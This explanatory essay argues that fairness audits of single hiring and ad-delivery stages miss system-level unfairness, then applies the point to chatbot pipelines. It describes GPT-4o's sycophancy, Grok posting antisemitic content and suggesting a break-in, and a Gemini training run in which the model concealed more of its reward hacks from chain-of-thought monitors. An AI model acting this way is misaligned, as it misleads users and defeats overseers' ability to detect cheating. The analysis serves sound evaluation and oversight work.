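New York's hiring audits and the duties in the EU's AI Act both apply to one tool or system at a time. Theorists have proved that a system can be unfair even when each of its parts is fair, so checking the parts separately isn't enough. Bower and colleagues studied how fairness between groups carries through two stages of hiring. Dwork and Ilvento studied fairness between individuals in *Fairness Under Composition* (2018), as did Dwork and colleagues in later work. These results hold even when the data are complete and the auditors are careful.

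### Similar people, similar chances

The impact ratios in hiring audits compare group averages, so a tool can pass while treating two equally qualified women very differently. Individual fairness is a stricter standard that requires a system to give similar people similar chances. It applies to every pair of people:

d(C(u), C(v)) ≤ α × D(u, v)

Here u and v are any two people, and D(u, v) is how much they differ for the task at hand, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (the greatest possible). C is the system, and C(u) gives person u's chance of each outcome, such as a 70% chance of an interview and a 30% chance of rejection. The distance d measures how far apart the two people's chances are. For a yes-or-no decision, it is the difference between their chances of a yes. The number α limits how much the system may magnify differences between people, and it is 1 in the strict version.

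Suppose two applicants differ by 0.1 in their qualifications. Under the strict version, their chances of an interview may differ by at most 10 percentage points, so 50% and 60% would be acceptable but 50% and 70% would not. If α were 2, the limit would be 20 points and both pairs would be acceptable. Two equally qualified applicants must have equal chances, whatever α is.

The measure D depends on the task. Two people can be identical as candidates for a warehouse job but very different as customers for a shop, which can make the combined system unfair when the employer and the shop compete for the same ad slot.

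### Two fair advertisers and one ad slot

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men are equally qualified for a job, and the employer bids to show its ad to all of them. A shop selling baby goods bids only for new parents, who make up 600 of the women and 200 of the men. The shop treats all new parents alike and everyone else alike, so both advertisers are fair at their own task. The shop bids more than the employer, so it wins whenever both bid for the same person.

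| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| See the shop's ad | 600 (60%) | 200 (20%) |
| See the job ad | 400 (40%) | 800 (80%) |

The job ad reaches women at half the rate of men, although neither advertiser considered gender. The gap between individuals is even wider. Of two equally qualified women, the one with a new baby has no chance of seeing the job ad, and the other is certain to see it.

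Dwork and Ilvento express a person's chance of seeing the lower bidder's ad as

(1 − p) × p′

where p is the chance that the higher bidder wants the person and p′ is the chance that the lower bidder does. Their proof uses two people who are equally suited to the job but appeal differently to the shop. A fair employer must give both the same p′. Because p differs, the product differs too, and the two people's chances of seeing the job ad are unequal.

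The full theorem shows that for any two tasks on which people differ by degrees, there are advertisers who are fair alone but unfair in competition, whichever rule the platform uses to break ties. In the example, breaking ties with a coin toss would narrow the gap, but the job ad would still reach only 70% of women and 90% of men. Lambrecht and Tucker's STEM ad reached fewer women because women cost more to reach, which suggests that the problem also occurs in real markets.

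Dwork and Ilvento offer a remedy that a platform could apply without changing either advertiser's system. Before looking at who the person is, the platform picks one advertiser at random. It then shows that advertiser's ad if the advertiser wants the person, and otherwise leaves the slot empty. If both advertisers are equally likely to be picked, the job ad would reach 50% of women and 50% of men, but 20% of women and 40% of men would see no ad. In a small simulation, the method cut the total value of the decisions by about half, and adjusting the two systems to compensate still left a loss of about 40%. A platform that earns money from each ad would have little reason to adopt it.

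Showing the ad to equal numbers of men and women may not fix the problem. Suppose the employer first bid for a random half of each group, and its ad reached 200 women and 400 men. To correct the imbalance, it then bids for every woman. The ad now reaches 400 women and 400 men, so an audit by gender finds no disparity, but none of the 600 new mothers sees the ad. The employer might not be able to detect this, because collecting data on whether people have children may be illegal.

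### A fair system with a part that looks unfair

Conversely, a stage that looks biased can make the whole system fair. Dwork and Ilvento illustrate this with a school where soccer tryouts come before orchestra tryouts, and students who make the soccer team can't join the orchestra.

Suppose two students are equally good musicians. One also plays soccer and has a 50% chance of making the team, so she reaches the orchestra tryout half the time. The other always reaches it. If the orchestra accepts each of them 60% of the time at the tryout, their overall chances of joining are 30% and 60%. The orchestra can make both chances 30% by turning away the second student half the time before hearing her play.

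An auditor who examined only the orchestra would find that it accepts soccer players at twice the rate of equally good musicians who don't play soccer. Dwork and Ilvento call such a finding a "false alarm". They conclude that testing a component without understanding the whole system can't safely show whether the system is fair.

The correction works only if the orchestra knows each student's chance of reaching the tryout and that chance isn't zero. No adjustment by the orchestra could help a student whom the soccer team always takes, just as no screening tool can help someone who never saw the job ad. If the school canceled soccer, the correction would become unfair, because soccer players would join the orchestra at a rate of 60% and other students at 30%. The method also lowers the second student's chance without raising the first's. And courts may not accept an imbalance at one stage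 as justification for an imbalance at another, since in *Teal* a favorable final result did not excuse an unequal test.

### Equal chances of joining a team, unequal rewards

In the soccer example, a student's chance at the second stage did not depend on who else reached it. But many real decisions compare the people who remain. A manager might promote the best performer on a team, so each person's prospects depend on their teammates. Dwork and colleagues showed that two fair stages of this kind can treat similar people in arbitrarily different ways.

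Their simplest example uses fixed teams. A company divides 20 equally qualified employees into four teams of five and picks one team at random for a project. Everyone has a 25% chance of being picked, so the selection is fair. A manager then decides on bonuses. Every member of the chosen team gets a full bonus if the company picked Team 3, and nobody gets one if it picked any other team. The manager treats members of the same team identically, so this stage also passes its audit.

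Over the whole pipeline, members of Team 3 have a 25% chance of a bonus and everyone else has none. Among employees who work on the project, the chances are 100% for Team 3 and 0% for everyone else. All 20 were equally qualified, so no value of α would make this fair.

An auditor who compares only the people selected can't find the unfairness, because it is between teams and the company picks only one. The auditor sees five people with no bonus if the company picks Team 1, or five people with a full bonus if it picks Team 3. To find the unfairness, the auditor would have to test the bonus rule on teams the company did not pick, or watch the company make many selections.

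Ordinary pay policies can have the same effect. In one example from Dwork and colleagues, each team splits a bonus pool of 100, and better-qualified members get more.

| Team A: qualification | Team A: bonus | Team B: qualification | Team B: bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 35 | 0.8 | 57 |
| 0.8 | 35 | 0.6 | 36 |
| 0.7 | 25 | 0.3 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

Within each team, the bonuses follow qualifications. But the best person on Team B gets 57, while two equally qualified people on Team A get 35 each. Someone rated 0.6 on Team B also gets more than someone rated 0.7 on Team A.

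A company that has trouble keeping minority employees might try to help by placing its most talented minority hires together for mutual support and spreading talented majority hires across other teams. The minority hires then compete with one another for bonuses and promotions, as the top two people on Team A do. Separating them would fix this, but it would hurt them if the company paid everyone on a team the same bonus based on the team's average quality. In the example, that policy gives 60 to each member of Team A and 40 to each member of Team B. Whether the hiring stage is fair therefore depends on a pay policy that the company might not have chosen yet.

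A company could also exploit this deliberately by building teams in which nearly every minority member has a slightly better-qualified majority colleague. An auditor who checked the average quality of each group's teams would find little difference, but almost every promotion would go to a majority employee. Dwork and colleagues showed that such a scheme is practical to construct while giving similar people similar chances of joining a team. They note that outsiders would struggle to tell the scheme from an honest policy.

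### Why the final outcome is not enough

Evaluating the whole pipeline would show that only Team 3 can win a bonus. But Dwork and colleagues give three reasons not to judge a pipeline only as a single unit. Such an evaluation gives the designer of any one stage no guidance. It treats the whole pipeline as fixed, although employers often need to change one part, such as pay when the job market shifts. It can also miss kinds of unfairness that arise between the stages.

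They illustrate the last reason with job offers. Suppose Alice and Bob differ by 0.1 in their qualifications, and a company gives each a 10% chance of an offer but never hires both. Alice's offer comes with a 90% chance of promotion after a year, and Bob's with a 10% chance. Before the company chooses anyone, Alice has a 9% chance of being hired and promoted and Bob has a 1% chance. This gap of 8 percentage points is within the 10 that individual fairness allows, but the gap in the chance of promotion for people holding an offer is 80 points.

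The first comparison counts everyone and treats people who get no offer as having no chance of promotion. Because most people get no offer, it dilutes differences among those who do. Dwork and colleagues suggest that it suits decisions that come close together, such as résumé screening followed immediately by interviews. The second comparison counts only those selected and matters more when the later decision comes long after the first, as with promotions. A complete evaluation needs both, because comparing only those selected would miss anyone unfairly excluded at the start.

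People with the same average chances can also be treated differently. Suppose Charlie and Danielle are equally qualified and equally likely to get a job offer. Any offer Danielle gets comes with a 70% chance of promotion. If Charlie gets an offer, there is a 70% chance that it guarantees promotion and a 30% chance that it rules promotion out. Their average chances of promotion are the same, but Charlie learns from his offer whether he will be promoted, and Danielle doesn't. To detect this difference, an auditor has to compare the full range of offers each person might get.

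### Preparing the first stage for later ones

Dwork and colleagues propose designing the first stage so that it stays fair with any later stage from a declared family. A company can't foresee every bonus policy it will use, but it can state limits that all of them will fall within. The people who select the team need to know only those limits. They must give similar people similar chances of ending up in situations that the later stage will treat alike.

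One such limit is that swapping a team member for a similar person must not change the newcomer's treatment much. A team that includes Alice must then be about as likely as the same team with Bob in her place. Drawing any five of the 20 employees at random meets this condition, but the four fixed teams do not, because most swaps would produce a team that could never occur.

Another possible limit is to let the later stage consider only how many people of each quality level are on a team, not who they are. The company can then decide how many people it wants from each level and use any individually fair method to choose among them. This leaves it room to build a balanced team, as long as similar levels have similar selection rates.

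Dwork and colleagues proved that giving similar people similar chances of similar situations is sufficient for fairness across the whole family of possible later stages. For some broad families, it is also necessary. The guarantee no longer holds if the later stage goes outside its limits, for example if the company switches to equal bonuses because it dislikes the person who was about to get the largest one. Some families vary so much that no first stage can be fair with every later stage in them. The method also assumes that both stages use the same measure of similarity, which is unsuitable when one stage selects engineers and the next selects managers.

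### When fairness carries through

The simplest safe case is a later stage that evaluates each person without considering who else is present. If both stages are individually fair, equally qualified people then always have equal overall chances. For people who differ a little, the gap in their chances can still grow. If one applicant has a 90% chance at each of two independent stages and another has a 50% chance, their overall chances are 81% and 25%, so the gap grows from 40 points to 56. With two strictly fair stages, it can never more than double.

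Several chances at the same goal have a similar effect. If each college accepts one student 50% of the time and another 10%, applying to two colleges gives the first student a 75% chance of at least one place and the second a 19% chance. The gap is again 56 points, and it falls below the original 40 only at nine applications. Dwork and Ilvento proved that the original limit holds if every student has at least a 50% chance at every college.

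For groups, Bower and colleagues used a standard called equal opportunity, under which qualified people have the same chance of success whichever group they belong to:

Pr(hired | qualified, group A) = Pr(hired | qualified, group B)

Pr means probability, and the vertical bar means "given that". They found that two fair stages of hiring together meet this standard under three conditions. Nobody can be hired without an interview. People who could do the job must have the same chance of an interview in both groups. Of those people, the ones who are interviewed must have the same chance of being hired in both groups. The overall chance of being hired is the product of these two rates, so it is also equal across the groups.

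The same reasoning shows that a correction can be made at either stage. In Bower and colleagues' example of 90 majority and 10 minority applicants, tripling the minority's chance of an interview gives it 5 of the 20 interviews, while tripling its chance of a job after the interview leaves it with 2 interviews. Both methods produce an average of 0.5 minority hires and 1.5 majority hires.

The condition on interviews is the most likely to fail, because interviewers may judge something other than the ability to do the job. Dwork and Ilvento describe a similar failure in college admissions. A college admits ten equally able students, two of whom can pay their own way. The financial aid office can't afford to help everyone, so it gives each of the ten the same chance of full aid, say 30%. Both offices treat all ten students alike, but the two who can pay are able to attend with or without aid,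 while the other eight have only a 30% chance of being able to attend.

Equal opportunity also does not compare individuals within a group. If all four fixed teams had the same mix of men and women, the bonus scheme would satisfy equal opportunity for gender, even though 15 of the 20 employees could never receive a bonus.

### How far the proofs reach

All the results on individual fairness assume that people agree on how similar any two candidates are. Dwork and Ilvento acknowledge that the need for such a measure is the main barrier to using individual fairness in practice. An auditor of the warehouse job would have to put a number on the difference between five years in a small depot and three in a large one. The group version doesn't need this measure, but it still requires knowing who is qualified.

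Strict individual fairness also rules out the hard cutoffs that many real systems use. If a tool interviews everyone who scores 70 and nobody who scores 69, two nearly identical people get opposite results, so the tool fails this standard on its own. The theorems about fair components therefore assume a stricter standard than most employers' systems meet. This makes them stronger evidence against relying on component audits, but it also means they describe current hiring software less exactly.

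The proofs show that fair components can form an unfair system, but Dwork and Ilvento's simulation gives a rough idea of how often this happens. They created 100 imaginary students at a time, each with a random level of suitability for a seminar and for a free pizza lunch held at the same hour. They trained a fair system to issue invitations to each event, then tried several rules for handling students selected for both. The table shows the share of student pairs whose chances of being invited differed by more than individual fairness allows.

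| Rule when both events want a student | Pairs in violation, pizza | Pairs in violation, seminar |
|---|---|---|
| Seminar always wins | 23.0% | None |
| Pizza always wins | None | 19.8% |
| Coin toss | 20.5% | 14.0% |
| Students better suited to pizza get it more often | 41.8% | 21.0% |

Most violations were small, exceeding the limit by 3 to 7 percentage points on average, but the largest in each trial averaged between 12 and 41 points. The results suggest that unfair combinations don't require a contrived setup. They don't show how often such combinations would occur in a real ad auction, where the bidders, budgets and variation between people would all be different.

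*A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (2024) extends the negative results to systems in which software decides some cases and passes the rest to a human expert. It gives an example in which the software and the expert each satisfy equal opportunity alone, but the most accurate way of dividing the cases between them does not. This can happen because a decision-maker who is fair over all cases may be unfair over some of them. Suppose that half the qualified people in each of two groups have long résumés and half have short ones. The software approves only the long résumés in group A and only the short ones in group B, while the expert approves a random half of everyone, so each approves half the qualified people in both groups when working alone. If the expert takes over the short résumés, the approval rate for qualified people becomes 75% in group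 A and 25% in group B.

*From Models to Systems* (2024) applies the pipeline results to recommenders, where the retrieval stage may have goals unrelated to those of the final stage. The earlier results carry over directly when an item can qualify in only one way, but judging retrieval quality becomes more complicated when an item can qualify in several ways.

*On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024), however, gives fairness guarantees for adding a processing step before or after an individually fair model. These guarantees are possible when each step handles people separately and increases the differences between them by a limited factor. If one step at most doubles a difference and the next at most triples it, together they multiply it by at most six. The bonus rule in the fixed-team example has no such limit, because it depends on the whole team.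 According to *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023), Wang and colleagues also found that making a recommender's individual components fairer can make the whole system fairer.

Component audits can still be useful despite these results. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), which describes methods developed inside a large technology company, treats measuring each model as a necessary first step. It warns that these measurements may not support conclusions about the overall system, and that the field lacked established ways to measure systems that combine several models.

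The same difficulty applies when one language model's output becomes another's input. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) argues that even if two language models were each guaranteed to be fair, their combination would not be. It also suggests that a capable model might eventually enforce fairness on another model's output. However, it warns that using one too early could make matters worse, because its developers may not understand its blind spots well enough to guard against them.

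## Chatbot faults that came from training signals and surrounding software

The proofs that fair components can form an unfair system concern decisions about people, such as whom to interview. A chatbot is also a pipeline, in which the developer trains a language model in several steps and then connects it to software that adds instructions, passes along earlier messages and may filter the replies. OpenAI, xAI and Google have each described a fault that one of these stages caused and that a later test missed or could have missed.

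### Several reward signals, one score

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

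To build these updates, OpenAI first trains a base model on ideal responses written by people or other models, a step called supervised fine-tuning. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which OpenAI rates the model's responses to prompts and adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely.

OpenAI's rating combines several reward signals, which score whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, the company's description of how its models should behave. The signals OpenAI chooses and the weight it gives each one shape what the model learns.

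OpenAI's account doesn't give the weights or the formula, but a simple weighted average shows how changes that each look harmless can fail when combined. In this invented example, a user asks about a weak business plan, and the model can give a frank answer or a flattering one. The developer is considering two new signals that both favor answers users enjoy.

| | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
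|---|---|---|
| Score on the primary signal | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Score on each new signal | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Total with the primary signal only | **0.80** | 0.50 |
| Total with 75% primary, 25% one new signal | **0.725** | 0.60 |
| Total with 50% primary, 25% each new signal | 0.65 | **0.70** |

The frank answer still scores higher when either new signal is added alone, so testing each change separately would reveal no problem. When both are added, the flattering answer scores higher. Each new signal has the same weight as in its own test, but the primary signal's share of the total has dropped from 75% to 50%.

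OpenAI thinks something similar happened to GPT-4o. The company often tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them in one model. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

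OpenAI called this an early assessment. It reported no experiment that removed one change at a time, so how much the new signal contributed is uncertain. Memory is an even less certain cause, because OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI's shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

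Researchers are still developing ways to trace a model's behavior to a particular part of its training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common, and notes that work on the subject currently relies mostly on qualitative arguments. Sometimes a different training stage is the one to examine first. The title of a study by Google DeepMind's safety team, *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, attributes the safety behavior of Google's Gemini models to supervised fine-tuning.

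### What OpenAI's tests showed before the launch

OpenAI did test the combined model, so its mistake was not simply that it had tested the parts separately.

| Check | What it examined | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Math, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good results |
| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
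| Expert testers | Hands-on conversations with the model | Some thought its behavior felt slightly off |

None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work had not been incorporated into the launch process. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly tested for direct harm by malicious users, so a model that praised a sincere user's bad plan could pass them.

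The A/B test compared the new model with the old one on real users. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to training. A model trained to get thumbs-ups should do well on a test that counts them, so the good result was weak evidence that the model was helping people. Meta's housing-ad targets had a similar weakness, since an ad could meet them without reaching more people.

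Only the expert testers gave a warning, and it was vague. They were more concerned about the model's tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their unease and favorable numbers, and it launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision. The company didn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, so we can't tell from one incident how reliable their judgment is.

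The release reached all users on Friday, April 25. OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it saw that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the instructions that a developer sends to the model along with each user's messages. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

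OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and explain known limitations in update announcements. It said it would revise its use of feedback to emphasize long-term satisfaction. These commitments address the gap that OpenAI found, but a sycophancy test will not detect other traits that nobody has thought to measure, and the company acknowledged that its evaluations won't catch everything.

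### An unchanged Grok model with old instructions

OpenAI's Sunday-night repair changed ChatGPT's behavior without changing the model. According to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, the same kind of change caused harm there. xAI's Grok model powers several services, including an account that replies to people on X, the social network xAI owns. On July 8, 2025, that account praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and suggested ways to break into a user's house. It repeated a trope common among neo-Nazis more than 100 times in an hour, according to a letter from US lawmakers, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025).

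xAI apologized that Saturday. Its statement, which KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes, blamed an update to "a code path upstream of the @grok bot" that had been active for 16 hours. The company said this code was independent of the language model. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* explains that an outdated instruction had slipped into the system prompt and led the bot to copy the tone and context of posts on X, even extremist ones.

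The company gave members of Congress more detail in August, in a letter that Jewish Insider obtained. Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, wrote that the update had accidentally reactivated old instructions. One was to "tell it like it is", and another was to strictly reflect the user's tone. Lim said these instructions made the bot put engagement ahead of responsible behavior. She also said that xAI had not changed the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning, and that other services using the model had behaved normally.

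A reply from the bot depends on more than the model:

reply = model(instructions + posts in the conversation + user's request)

An evaluator who tests only the model supplies the instructions and the conversation. If xAI's account is right, the same test would have given the same results before, during and after those 16 hours, apart from random variation, because the model was the same throughout. The fault appeared only when the old instructions met the wrong kind of post:

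| Bot's instructions | Conversation with ordinary posts | Conversation with extremist posts |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | Normal reply | Normal reply |
| Outdated | Reply in an ordinary tone | Extremist reply |

Testing the model with the intended instructions covers only the top row. Testing the updated bot would reach the bottom row, but could still miss the fault if all the sample conversations were polite. To find the fault, a tester would have needed both the live instructions and the kind of material the bot encountered on X.

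It is unclear which tests, if any, the update had passed. Lim wrote that xAI conducts "extensive evaluations" before every update, but also that this bug departed sharply from the company's usual processes. Either nobody tested the bot with the old instructions active, or the tests didn't reveal what those instructions would do.

Users revealed the fault, and while xAI was removing the posts, Grok's account credited X's millions of users with helping it identify problems quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* recounts that X users were also the first to notice two earlier faults that year. In one, an engineer had told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. After the July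 incident, xAI deleted the old instructions, added tests before release and published data about the bot so that outsiders could examine it.

### Disputes about xAI's explanation

The timing suggests that xAI's explanation is incomplete, because the faulty update can't have caused replies that came before it. According to Lim, the update went live on July 7, a day before the posts of July 8. But The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade* recounts that Gizmodo had already reported strange replies from Grok on Sunday, July 6, including a familiar conspiracy theory about Jewish executives in Hollywood.

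One possible cause is a different set of instructions. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI changed Grok's public instructions over the July 4 weekend to include one not to avoid claims that were "politically incorrect". This change was also upstream of the model, but xAI made it on purpose. If this change contributed, the problem did come from outside the model, as the company said, but it was not only a bug.

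Some critics thought the model itself was at fault. Czopek concluded that Grok's training and the material it draws on had probably contributed, along with its instructions. A group of House members asked xAI why people shouldn't conclude that the posts reflected biases in the training data and the model. The computer scientist Talia Ringer expected a real solution to require retraining and thought editing the instructions would help only a little, according to Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*. Ringer said this before xAI published its explanation.

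xAI's early statements also suggested that the fault was in the model. A July 8 post on Grok's account stated that xAI could update the model where its training needed improvement. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please.

These explanations can be partly reconciled. If the model didn't change, something else must have triggered the burst of posts on July 8, plausibly the old instructions. But those instructions would only have this effect on a model that followed them, and another model might have refused to imitate an extremist. Testing the model alone would not have revealed that xAI's software was sending outdated instructions, but it could have revealed that Grok would obey such instructions. Running the same instructions and conversations through several models would show how much of the fault was specific to Grok.

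### When training changes what an evaluator reads

In the third case, a training run at Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning, according to *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before answering, and evaluators read it to find out how a model reached its answer and whether it cheated.

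A shortcut here means reward hacking, or earning a high score without doing the task properly. In one test from the Google DeepMind study, a model must solve an algorithmic problem quickly while a script it can't edit measures the time. An automated grader then counts how often the model cheats.

Evaluators value a model's written reasoning because results alone can hide a lot. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that monitors did far worse when they saw only a model's actions and final outputs than when they read its reasoning. But the reasoning is useful evidence only if the model keeps describing what it is doing. OpenAI had earlier warned that training a model not to think about reward hacking may improve its performance for a while but can also teach it to hide its intentions.

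Google's accidental penalty had a similar effect. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes. The passage reports three measurements:

| What Google measured | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Frequency of terms related to hacking | Fell by 61% |
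| Share of reward hacks that the model did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The first two figures are relative changes. The 36.4% in the last row is a share of the model's reward hacks, not the share of all tasks on which it secretly cheated. The passage doesn't include the model's overall rate of cheating.

Readers can also easily misread the 61% as a fall in the number of shortcuts that the model openly discussed. Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and the number then grew by 26%, in line with the features that Google measured.

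| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |

On these assumptions, openly mentioned shortcuts fell by only about 10%, while unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. For mentioned shortcuts to fall by 61%, the total number of shortcuts would have had to drop by almost half, which doesn't fit the 26% rise. The 61% figure therefore reflects the model's wording more than its use of shortcuts. The model might, for example, have discussed each shortcut more briefly or used different words.

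An evaluator who searched the reasoning for mentions of hacking would have seen a large improvement while the behavior was probably getting worse. Google's figures show the problem because the company also examined the solutions. The run was small and didn't contribute to any model that Google released, so it had not passed a launch test.

Google also compared this run with a similar one in which the model's reasoning was no longer visible to the training process. In that run, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that penalizing the reasoning caused the drop, although two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a released model.

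OpenAI recommends against strong training pressure on a model's reasoning for this reason. It suggests that a separate model could summarize reasoning that is unsuitable for the public, so that users see the summary and evaluators can still read the original.

### How far the comparison with ad delivery goes

Of these cases, the GPT-4o update is most like skewed ad delivery. Facebook used predicted clicks to choose who saw an ad, and OpenAI used thumbs-ups to help choose which answers to encourage. Clicks and thumbs-ups are quick reactions that a company can easily collect in large numbers. In both cases, a later test measured something narrower than the harm. A hiring audit covers only the people who applied, and OpenAI's A/B test measured whether users liked the model, not whether its advice was good for them.

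An auditor can measure the harm from skewed delivery by comparing groups, because one group gets less than another. This method can miss sycophancy, which can hurt everyone equally. If GPT-4o had flattered men and women at the same rate, their impact ratio would have been 1.0 and the fault would have been just as serious. An evaluator therefore needs a standard for acceptable answers, such as the Model Spec, which explicitly discourages sycophancy.

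Chatbot faults can still affect some people more than others. Grok's posts attacked Jews, and OpenAI worried about sycophancy's effects on mental health and emotional reliance. Those effects could be worse for vulnerable people. But neither harm depends on a group receiving fewer replies than its share.

People harmed by a chatbot are also more likely to notice the harm. People who read Grok's posts could report them within hours, but a woman who never sees a job ad can't complain about it. The fault in Google's training run was hard to notice, like the missing ad, because it removed part of the record that would have revealed it.

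In each chatbot case, one company controlled every stage. OpenAI could restore an old model and xAI could delete an instruction, whereas an employer whose job ad reaches mostly men can't change Meta's delivery system. Yet controlling the whole pipeline didn't prevent either fault, so divided ownership is not the only reason tests miss upstream problems.

### A model's score and a product's behavior

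By 2026, developers were reporting on a model's protections as several layers. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon has separate sections for the model's training, the safeguards that operate while it answers, and the monitoring of accounts after launch. It also assesses the risk of misuse separately from the safeguards against it. A user can't tell from the result for one layer how the finished product will behave.

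Suppose that, tested separately, a model answers 30% of harmful requests and a filter blocks 90% of them. If their failures are independent, a product that combines them answers 3% of harmful requests. But the requests that get past the model may also be the ones that get past the filter. If the filter blocks only half of the requests the model would answer, the product answers 15% of harmful requests, five times the rate calculated from the separate tests. If a developer connects the same model to a service without the filter, that service answers 30%.

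The same model can therefore behave well in one product and badly in another. This mattered to the US Department of Defense, which announced a $200 million contract with xAI days after Grok's posts in July 2025. If xAI's explanation is correct, the posts came from software that connected Grok to X, and a military version might not have the same fault. But even if the model passed a test on its own, the military version could still be unsafe, because it would have its own instructions and connections. Jewish House Democrats asked whether the department had audited Grok for similar problems and whether Musk could change the outputs of the government version. In a later letter, Senate Democrats asked about safeguards for Grok on the department's networks, citing the 2025 posts and Grok's more recent generation of nonconsensual sexual images of people.

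Evaluators can get closer to real use by testing with real requests. The Google DeepMind study used 50,000 random, anonymized prompts that people had sent through Google's AI Studio, as well as tests designed to provoke bad behavior. Automated graders looked for problems in the model's reasoning and responses. The researchers warned that many of the flagged cases were probably false alarms.

When the behavior is rare, most of the responses a grader flags can be false alarms. Suppose 50 of the 50,000 responses contain a real problem, and the grader finds all of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag about 550 responses, and only about 9% of those would be real problems. A person would have to read the flagged responses to estimate how often the model misbehaves.

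Real requests also don't help if nobody has a test for the relevant trait. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, which could make its reasoning less reliable as evidence. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures it did not yet exist.

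## What an end-to-end evaluation should require

An evaluator can follow people through the whole pipeline and state which parts nobody checked, though no procedure can guarantee that the evaluator will think to measure the right thing. For a job like the warehouse supervisor's, the evaluation has seven steps.

1. Map every stage, with its owner and its objective. The owner usually holds the data. The objective hints at which way a gap will run, since a stage tuned for cheap clicks will tend to reach whichever group costs less. The map should include steps that involve no prediction, such as ad review, and mark any that nobody can document.

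2. Fix the comparison population before the first selection and before looking at the results. The supervisor ad, whose viewers were 20% women, had a skew of 30 percentage points against its eligible audience. Against local forklift drivers, of whom perhaps 25% are women, the skew would be 5 points. An auditor who picks the population afterward can pick the answer.

3. Count the outcome in people. Impressions can hide everyone who never saw the ad. A ratio can also improve because men lost opportunities, so the report should give each group's numbers as well. When a harm doesn't depend on group membership, as with a chatbot's flattery, the evaluator should count the people who received a bad answer.

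4. Measure at every handover. Each owner records how many people from each group entered and left its stage, using the same group definitions as the other owners. It also keeps a random sample of the people it rejected, so that an auditor can judge whether they belonged among those who passed.

5. Test which stage caused the gap. The counts show where people dropped out, but the cause may lie earlier, as when a picture in the ad discourages women from applying.

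6. Retest when any stage changes, and at regular intervals even if none does. A screening tool's results depend on who applies, so a change to ad delivery can make an old audit of the tool obsolete. Rival advertisers' prices also shift without notice.

7. Name the stages that nobody examined. If an auditor tested only the screening tool, the summary should state that ad delivery and interviews remain untested. Otherwise an employer may read the tool's impact ratio of 1.0 as a result for the whole job.

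### Dividing a gap among the stages

Suppose delivery, application and screening have ratios of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, dividing the women's rate by the men's each time. The overall ratio is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.36. If equal numbers start, 36 women pass screening for every 100 men. The ratios multiply, so their logarithms add:

ln 0.36 = ln 0.5 + ln 0.9 + ln 0.8

−1.02 = −0.69 − 0.11 − 0.22

Dividing each stage's logarithm by the total gives its share of the gap.

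| Stage | Ratio | Share of the gap | Women per 100 men if only this stage became equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 0.5 | 68% | 72 |
| Application | 0.9 | 10% | 40 |
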